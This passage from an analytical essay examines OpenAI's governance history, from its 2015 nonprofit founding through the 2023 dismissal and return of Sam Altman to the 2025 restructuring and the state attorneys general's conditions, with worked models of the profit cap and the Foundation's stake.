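The public heard none of these doubts. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its aim as a nonprofit was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on human benefit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text released that day, in which OpenAI said AI should be as evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

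The announcement was also a recruiting pitch. OpenAI hoped its goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field", and for some people they apparently did. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, turned down $6 million a year from Google to join. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, but nobody could have counted on that in 2015, so joining was a costly signal at the time.

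Recruits may have expected OpenAI to be more open than its founders did. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI told the public in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

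OpenAI received far less in donations than it had announced. It said that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the following few years. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that OpenAI raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors.

### Early talk of a for-profit arm

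By the summer of 2017 the founders thought that donations would never pay for the computers they needed. In July Sutskever estimated that AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware, still far more than the nonprofit had. That month Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018 and at some point turn into a government project. Musk had just told him that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer.

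The plan broke down over who would be in charge. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold more than half of the shares and have initial control, although he wrote that this would "change quickly". On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk told them either to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

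Brockman's private notes from November 2017 became evidence in Musk's later lawsuit, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from them. Brockman wrote that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Musk was asking for a commitment on his own terms, including two more board seats, and that the others never gave it. This seems a fair reading of the notes, and it is honest to refuse a commitment one may not keep.

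It is harder to defend what the founders let outsiders believe. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also gave a principled reason, that their duty should be to humanity. But the founders clearly knew that nonprofit status earned them trust. They also knew how provisional it was, unlike the donors and recruits who took it as a sign of lasting commitment.

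Both sides chose these extracts to win a lawsuit, so other extracts may give a different impression. The trial didn't settle whether the founders had broken a promise, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and pay staff in equity. It employed most of OpenAI's roughly 100 people, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that the nonprofit exchanged certain assets for a capped stake, at an independently assessed value. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had no realistic alternative. GPT-3, the language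 model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI LP's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork began with this warning in a big purple box. The company's operating agreement, which the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain quotes, made the mission a contractual duty that ranked above profit. An investor who lost money because the board delayed a release would therefore have had a weak case against the board.

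Each investor's return also had a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most

100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

If an investor's returns were capped at $1 billion and his share of the profits would otherwise have been $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. If his share had been $300 million, he would have kept all of it. Below the cap, he would have gained from every extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder would.

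The cap was more useful against extreme gambles. Suppose a company can choose between a certain 20-fold return and a one-in-ten chance of a 1,000-fold return, with nothing otherwise. An ordinary shareholder who cares only about the average return prefers the gamble, which averages 100-fold. With the cap, the gamble pays at most 100-fold and averages only 10-fold, so the certain return is better. OpenAI made essentially this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that capped returns give shareholders less incentive to risk deploying something catastrophic. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock.

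The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on every decision to pay investors. These directors were in much the same position as the trustee in the earlier example.

The 2019 structure was nevertheless very different from what Altman had proposed in 2015. Three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) now ran the company they were overseeing, and researchers had a financial stake in the products they were building. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes", so even the people who had signed the purple-box agreements could not be sure it would last.

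### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI and assist it. The 2019 agreements gave this promise more weight because investors had accepted in advance that they might lose money if OpenAI kept it. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization for "reduced or zero payouts to investors". But the agreements only protected the board from investors who objected, and didn't entitle a rival or a member of the public to demand that OpenAI stop competing.

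Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Altman's April 2026 principles leave the promise out. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This widens the range of possible partners but drops both the trigger and the commitment to stop competing. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the 2018 clause seems to have been written for a single project pulling ahead. If several companies are close together, stopping to help one of them leaves the others racing. However, the clause was still in OpenAI's charter after the new principles came out, so readers can't easily tell whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

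### The five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI said this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman of the board. He was supposed to keep his job at the company, but he resigned the same day.

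The board had six members before the announcement. The four who remained were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The last three were independent directors who held no equity, and because a majority required four votes, they could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. The four did not need anyone else's permission, including Microsoft's, which had invested billions in the company but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

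Testimony at the 2026 trial gave more detail on how the four reached their decision. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had prepared a 52-page document for the board. Toner said there was no single cause, according to Newsday. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He criticized how it had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

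Microsoft first backed the new leadership. It said on the Friday that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). Over the weekend, talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America.

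On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News.

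Many of the staff also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth about $8.6 million. If the company collapsed, the sale would almost certainly not happen.

Reuters reports that the remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about it. OpenAI had already said in 2019 that it would consider merging with a value-aligned organization, but the directors were now discussing a merger when most of their staff were about to leave.

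On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at this point.

### The new board and the law firm's review

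Altman and Microsoft both had a say in who would oversee OpenAI next. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and having Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, approve a new one. WIRED reports that Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Microsoft then got a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

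In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings in March 2024, and OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the report itself stayed private. On the day the summary was published, Altman regained his board seat, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new directors.

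According to the summary, the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They had acted within their "broad discretion", but his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had also acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

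The finding about safety doesn't show that the dismissal had nothing to do with the mission, as Altman's defenders sometimes infer. A part-time board learns about safety problems mostly from the chief executive, so directors who can't believe him can't do their job even if they know of no dangerous product. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal is also weaker than it sounds, because boards often have good reason to replace a chief executive even when they are not obliged to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. He considered it appropriate to dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

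The new directors had far more experience running large organizations than those they replaced. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she worried they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who works on AI safety, which partly addresses her concern.

### Whether the nonprofit really had control

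Sceptics conclude that the nonprofit's control existed only on paper. The board made one decision that the company's largest investor and most of the staff strongly opposed, and it had to reverse it. Nadella had already written, in a 2022 email that WIRED quotes, that it made no sense for Microsoft to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". The vetoes of possible directors are probably the best evidence for the sceptics' view, since the nonprofit is supposed to choose the board itself.

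But the board had some power, since it was able to remove Altman. The dismissal took effect immediately, and no court overturned it. Altman had to negotiate with the directors to come back, and he spent more than three months off the board while lawyers examined his conduct. One of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on. These concessions were real, though small compared with what the directors had wanted.

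A more charitable explanation is that the board had real power and used it badly. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that the board rushed the process, lacked experience and took legal advice that "wasn't very good". Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the lack of candour behind it. The directors had a 52-page document but made almost none of it public. They had some excuse, since publishing details might have exposed colleagues who had spoken in confidence, and warning Altman would have given him time to organize against them. Still, they could have prepared a fuller explanation for Microsoft and the staff before acting. As it was, staff had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew when they couldn't assess the accusation against him.

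OpenAI's own view is closer to the third possibility, that staff and investors corrected a mistake. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that Altman had returned after a "wave of support" from virtually all employees, and called the claim that those employees acted for money "outrageous". They are right that signing the employees' letter doesn't reveal a motive. Many employees had joined for the mission and surely thought that a collapse would harm it. Sutskever, for example, put his own stake at risk by voting for the dismissal and only later supported Altman's return. For most employees, though, saving the company also meant saving their shares. Their near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the board, and few of them had seen the evidence on that question.

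I think the record fits the second explanation best.

The board might have kept more of the staff if it had prepared better, and Microsoft might have stayed neutral if the board had explained the dismissal more clearly. The dismissal could still have failed, because Altman, the staff and Microsoft could rebuild much of OpenAI outside the nonprofit's authority.

### The right to dismiss and the ability to bear the consequences

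The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no right to keep the staff. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so employees could leave whenever they liked, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by doing so. OpenAI also trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while Altman led the same people at a corporation with no charitable mission.

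Some invented scores illustrate the directors' problem. Suppose they rate how well each outcome serves the mission on a scale from 0 to 100. Keeping Altman scores 50, replacing him and keeping the staff scores 70, and replacing him and losing the staff scores 10. If *q* is the probability that the staff stay, dismissing him is worthwhile only if

70*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 50, so *q* > 2/3.

Directors who put *q* at 80% should dismiss him. Once nearly every employee has signed a letter threatening to leave, *q* is close to zero, and the same directors should take him back even if their opinion of him hasn't changed. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that they had been wrong about Altman and much better evidence that they had overestimated *q*, which matches WilmerHale's finding that they did not expect the dismissal to destabilize the company.

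A low *q* also weakens a board that never dismisses anyone. A chief executive who knows that the staff would follow him has less reason to fear the directors, and so to tell them things they won't like. Every director and executive at OpenAI has known since November 2023 how the staff responded to Altman's dismissal.

A board can raise *q* in advance by lining up a successor whom the staff trust, keeping its evidence in a form it can share, and not depending on a single supplier of computing power. It could also ask investors to agree not to hire the staff during a dispute, although the investors would probably want something in return. Paying staff less in equity would make recruiting harder, but it would also help, because staff would lose less if a dismissal lowered the company's value. All of these steps are easier for a charity that doesn't need billions of dollars from one partner.

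The promise to assist a rival depends on the same ability. The board could order OpenAI to stop competing, but the researchers whose help the rival needed could leave for a third company that was still competing.

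## OpenAI's restructuring: what the nonprofit gave up and what it received

Thirteen months after its board tried and failed to remove Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business and turn the nonprofit into a large grant-making charity. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 preserved that control but ended the nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. In return, the nonprofit received about 26% of the company's stock and a right to receive more.

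### What the law requires of a charity that gives up a business

American law lets a charity sell a business, but the charity must receive fair value and use the proceeds for its own purpose. For example, a charity that runs a children's hospital can sell it at fair value and spend the money on children's health. Its directors can't sell it to their friends for less than it is worth or spend the proceeds on an opera house.

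Delaware law is strict about charities with a narrow purpose. The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision of the state's supreme court. Under that decision, people who control such a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and they have no power to do anything that clearly threatens those goals. On this reading, a sale that defeats the charity's purpose is not allowed, even at a good price.

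OpenAI's nonprofit is a hard case because nobody is selling control of another leading AI developer, whereas a hospital charity that regrets a sale can buy another hospital. Not For Private Gain compared the nonprofit to an imagined charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. If that charity had sold control in 1943 to fund other good works, no amount of money would have let it carry out its purpose.

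OpenAI and its critics also disagree about what the charity's assets are. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI described them as principally the nonprofit's financial interests in the business, and said nobody had diverted them to private use. If OpenAI is right about what the assets are, exchanging one financial interest for another of fair value is enough to protect them. The critics regard control of the business as the charity's most valuable asset.

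### From the December 2024 plan to completion

The main reason OpenAI (2024) gave for the plan, announced on 27 December 2024, was its need for more capital. It had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by then major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to support health care, education and science. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the company free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

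OpenAI didn't say how much the nonprofit would receive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a January 2025 press report that put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking in its next funding round.

In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI called the bid a sham, and it may well have been one, since Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. But even an insincere bid made $30 billion hard to defend, because directors who must get fair value can't easily accept less than a third of what someone else has offered. They could reject the bid on the grounds that Musk's control would harm the mission, but they would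 then be conceding the critics' main argument against the plan, that who controls OpenAI matters more than what the charity is paid.

That month, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover, according to a press report cited in Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit's present power over the board may therefore have begun partly as a defence against Musk.

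In April two groups asked the attorneys general for different remedies. A petition from charities, labour leaders and foundations asked California to have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and given to charities independent of OpenAI. Those charities would have had no say over the technology. A letter from Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, asked both states to keep the nonprofit in control. Unless the attorneys general also replaced directors, this would have left control with the board that had just proposed giving it up.

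OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, crediting civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) gives the officials a larger role, attributing the new plan to their "engagement and prompting". The plan would still remove the cap on profits. Altman told employees that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Lawfare reported that critics then wrote to the attorneys general again, warning that the people making key decisions would no longer have a primary duty to the mission.

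The price rose over the following months. In September OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). At completion it was worth about $130 billion. The $97.4 billion bid from Musk's group was about 29% of the $340 billion valuation, close to the 26% the nonprofit received. That similarity doesn't prove that the bid raised the price, because the attorneys general were also pressing for more. The percentages also understate how well the nonprofit did, because Musk's group would have taken control in exchange for its money.

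No court decided whether the final terms were fair. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's information and its representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. Both states obtained commitments on safety and governance before letting the restructuring go ahead.

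### Ownership before and after

The table combines OpenAI's account with Not For Private Gain's comparison. OpenAI never published the nonprofit's earlier share, so the 2% figure comes from 2023 press reports.

| | Before the restructuring | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board managed the business itself | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors |
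| Who gets returns above the cap | The nonprofit | All stockholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Nonprofit's share | About 2%, plus everything above the cap | About 26% |
| Microsoft's share | A capped share of profits | About 27% |
| Staff and other investors | Capped shares of profits | About 47% |
| Nonprofit's right to further shares | None | A warrant that pays if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

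The Foundation's power over the board comes from special shares, so it does not depend on owning 26% of the company. Its ordinary stock still gives it some protection against other stockholders, who can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares have to agree. That percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares or the Foundation sells some of its own to pay for grants.

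A warrant is a right to receive shares later on set terms. The target for this one, a tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years, requires growth of about 16.6% a year. According to OpenAI, the number of shares the Foundation receives depends on how far the price exceeds the target when the warrant expires. Not For Private Gain warned that this would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. The temptation is probably modest, because only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, and a safety delay of several months in 2026 need not affect it much. The Foundation's 26% stake creates a similar temptation that is easier to overlook. Before the restructuring, a somewhat larger profit made little difference to the nonprofit unless investors had reached their caps, whereas now every rise in the share price gives it more money for charitable work.

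### What the cap was worth

At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion and a 26% stake $130 billion. The investors and staff therefore gave the nonprofit roughly $120 billion in stock, plus the warrant, in exchange for keeping profits above their caps. Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes and on the caps' total size, which OpenAI had not disclosed when the restructuring closed.

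A simple model gives an idea of the stakes. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for everyone with a financial claim on it, and let *T* be the value at which all investors and staff have reached their caps. Suppose that the nonprofit would have received 2% of everything up to *T* and all of the rest. Under the new terms it gets 26% of *V*. The model leaves out the warrant, taxes and new share issues. For *V* above *T*, the two arrangements are equal when

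0.02*T* + (*V* − *T*) = 0.26*V*, so *V* ≈ 1.32*T*.

The old terms are better for the nonprofit above that point, and the new ones are better below it. The table uses two invented values of *T*.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Old terms, *T* = $2 trillion | Old terms, *T* = $10 trillion | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.04 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 trillion |
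| $20 trillion | $18.04 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The nonprofit may well have gained from the exchange if OpenAI becomes only one of the world's largest companies, but it loses trillions if OpenAI becomes far more valuable than that. The cap on returns existed for the second outcome. OpenAI said in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

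Even a small chance of extreme success makes the old terms worth more on average. If OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion, the old terms have the higher average value once the chance of the larger outcome exceeds about 1% with *T* at $2 trillion, or about 2.3% with *T* at $10 trillion. The warrant narrows the gap, but to close it at a $20 trillion valuation, the warrant would have to give the Foundation another 64% of the company with *T* at $2 trillion, or another 25% with *T* at $10 trillion.

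OpenAI can reasonably reply that the chance of extreme success differs between the two sets of terms. If the cap drives investors away, OpenAI may never get near $20 trillion. Considering only that extreme outcome, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if keeping the cap would have cut the outcome's probability by more than about 71% (for *T* at $2 trillion) or 49% (for *T* at $10 trillion). That is a large effect, but not an absurd one for a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman's point about competition also supports OpenAI's case, because when many strong companies compete, each is less likely to earn enough to exceed its caps. The nonprofit's old claim was therefore worth less than it seemed in 2019.

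### What the Foundation has held and given

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These holdings, about $167 billion in total, made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that its stock was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

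The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of this was $40.5 million in grants awarded to 208 community organizations in December, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Foundation had owned its stock for only two months and could not have sold much of it quickly.

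The Foundation's pledges are much larger. On the day of the restructuring, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning defences against potential harm from AI, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. According to *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, the first $100 million for life sciences followed in April, with Alzheimer's disease among the targets.

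By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It reached its target for the year early, at least in commitments. But $1 billion is only about 0.5% of its $200 billion in assets. A private foundation of that size would generally have to pay out about 5% a year, or $10 billion, but the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity.

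Not For Private Gain found the pace of the Foundation's spending surprising, given that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the critical years are so close, money spent in 2040 will come too late to prepare for them. But a new charity can waste a lot of money if it spends $10 billion before it has the staff to choose well, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March. This is a fair excuse for 2026, but it will weaken each year. The critics also worry about what the Foundation pays for. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's grant saved money for the Group's stockholders.

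### The precedent of Blue Cross of California

California faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became companies. The best-known case is Blue Cross of California. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Because it kept the rest and remained a nonprofit, it argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity. Consumer groups and state officials disagreed. In 1996, after long negotiations with the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, the charitable value of the business went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Together they received more than $3 billion in cash and stock.

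The April 2025 petition drew on the health conversions of that period. OpenAI answered that the comparison "misses the mark", because its nonprofit was not converting and the cases the petition cited rested on a statute about health facilities. OpenAI looks right about the statute. But Blue Cross had also said it was not converting, when it held about 80% of the subsidiary, and the state still secured the value for charity. A nonprofit that keeps control can still lose charitable value when outsiders buy into its business on poor terms.

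Being far below 80% doesn't by itself make 26% a bad result for OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit in the Blue Cross case was the sole owner of Blue Cross's business before the share sale, whereas OpenAI's investors had supplied most of its capital and already had a claim to much of its profit.

The Californian foundations were separate from the insurer and gradually sold their WellPoint shares. Selling protected them if the company did badly, and let them make grants without worrying about its share price. They gave up any influence over WellPoint but could still serve their purpose, because money buys health care for poor people whoever owns the insurer. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, keeps its influence over OpenAI, has nearly all its wealth in the company, and shares most of its directors with it. OpenAI took advice from people who knew the Californian model. Robert Ross, a former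 chief executive of the California Endowment, served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, and Daniel Zingale, a former senior vice president of the endowment, convened it.

### Whether the exchange served the mission

OpenAI's case for restructuring is that controlling a company that has fallen behind does little for humanity. OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the money it did raise depended on changing that structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and both could offer researchers ordinary shares. If OpenAI ran out of capital, companies with no charity above them would probably build AGI first. The nonprofit would then have a worthless claim on profits above the cap and control over the release of models that no longer mattered.

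The restructuring also gives the charity money while it can still affect how AI develops. Profits above the cap would have arrived only after OpenAI had repaid investors many times over, perhaps long after AGI. Stock worth $130 billion can pay for medical research and cyber defences now. When the restructuring was completed, the nonprofit's stake was worth almost 950 times the roughly $137 million in cash that its early donors gave. OpenAI argues that the nonprofit sold nothing that needed a separate price, because it still appoints the board. OpenAI compares itself to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

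The critics argue from the wording of OpenAI's mission, which is to make AGI go well, whoever builds it. Brockman said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". More capital therefore serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of its competitors. Not For Private Gain argues that the best reason to think so was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first, which the December plan would have removed. The plan's other justification was that the board could not directly consider investors' interests under the existing structure. But the board could already consider them when doing so helped the mission, so the plan would only have added the freedom to consider them when it didn't.

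The final terms partly addressed this objection, since the mission still comes first in decisions about safety and security. In other decisions, OpenAI Group's directors may now weigh the mission against stockholders' interests. The nonprofit also lost its claim to AGI. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence excluded them. Neither safeguard survived, according to Not For Private Gain, which called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have decided that AGI was too important to sell. It can now stop a release on safety grounds, but it has no comparable right to withhold a safe and very profitable system because another arrangement would benefit humanity more.

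OpenAI evidently could raise capital without its nonprofit giving up control of the board, contrary to the argument it made when it proposed that change in December 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made $22.5 billion depend on a completed restructuring. SoftBank approved the money ten months after OpenAI's proposal, even though the nonprofit was staying in control.

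OpenAI's argument about the cap is stronger, because investors had specifically objected to the cap, but that doesn't mean the nonprofit had to give up most of the extreme gains. OpenAI could have given investors ordinary stock and given the Foundation a warrant large enough to leave it with most of the company's value above several trillion dollars.

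## The conditions set by California and Delaware, and how OpenAI has kept them

California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead only after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the conditions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). On paper, they give the Foundation considerable power over OpenAI Group, including the power to stop a model's release. By October 2026, the critics who audited OpenAI had not shown that it had clearly broken any of the conditions. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, and many of the conditions concern matters that outsiders can't check.

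### What the conditions require

California published its conditions in full as a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's conditions are almost the same, and its Department of Justice summarized them the next day.

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors through special shares called Class N stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's control of the company.

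The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. An attorney general who objects can't veto the plan, and still has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. This could matter soon, because OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing.

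On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule replaces the balancing that directors of a public benefit corporation normally do. Because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation, managers can't quietly drop it as they could an internal policy.

The rule limits which reasons directors may consider, but it doesn't require them to be cautious. Suppose they believe a new model would speed up medical research and slightly raise the risk of a serious cyberattack. They can't consider the revenue from releasing it, but they can consider the research, because that benefits humanity, and they may decide the benefit is worth the risk. A director who secretly cared about the revenue could give the same explanation. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain therefore urged the attorneys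 general to require that records be made at the time of important safety decisions, showing that they were based only on the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The power to halt a release is useful because OpenAI sets its thresholds in advance and may not foresee every danger. The company and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

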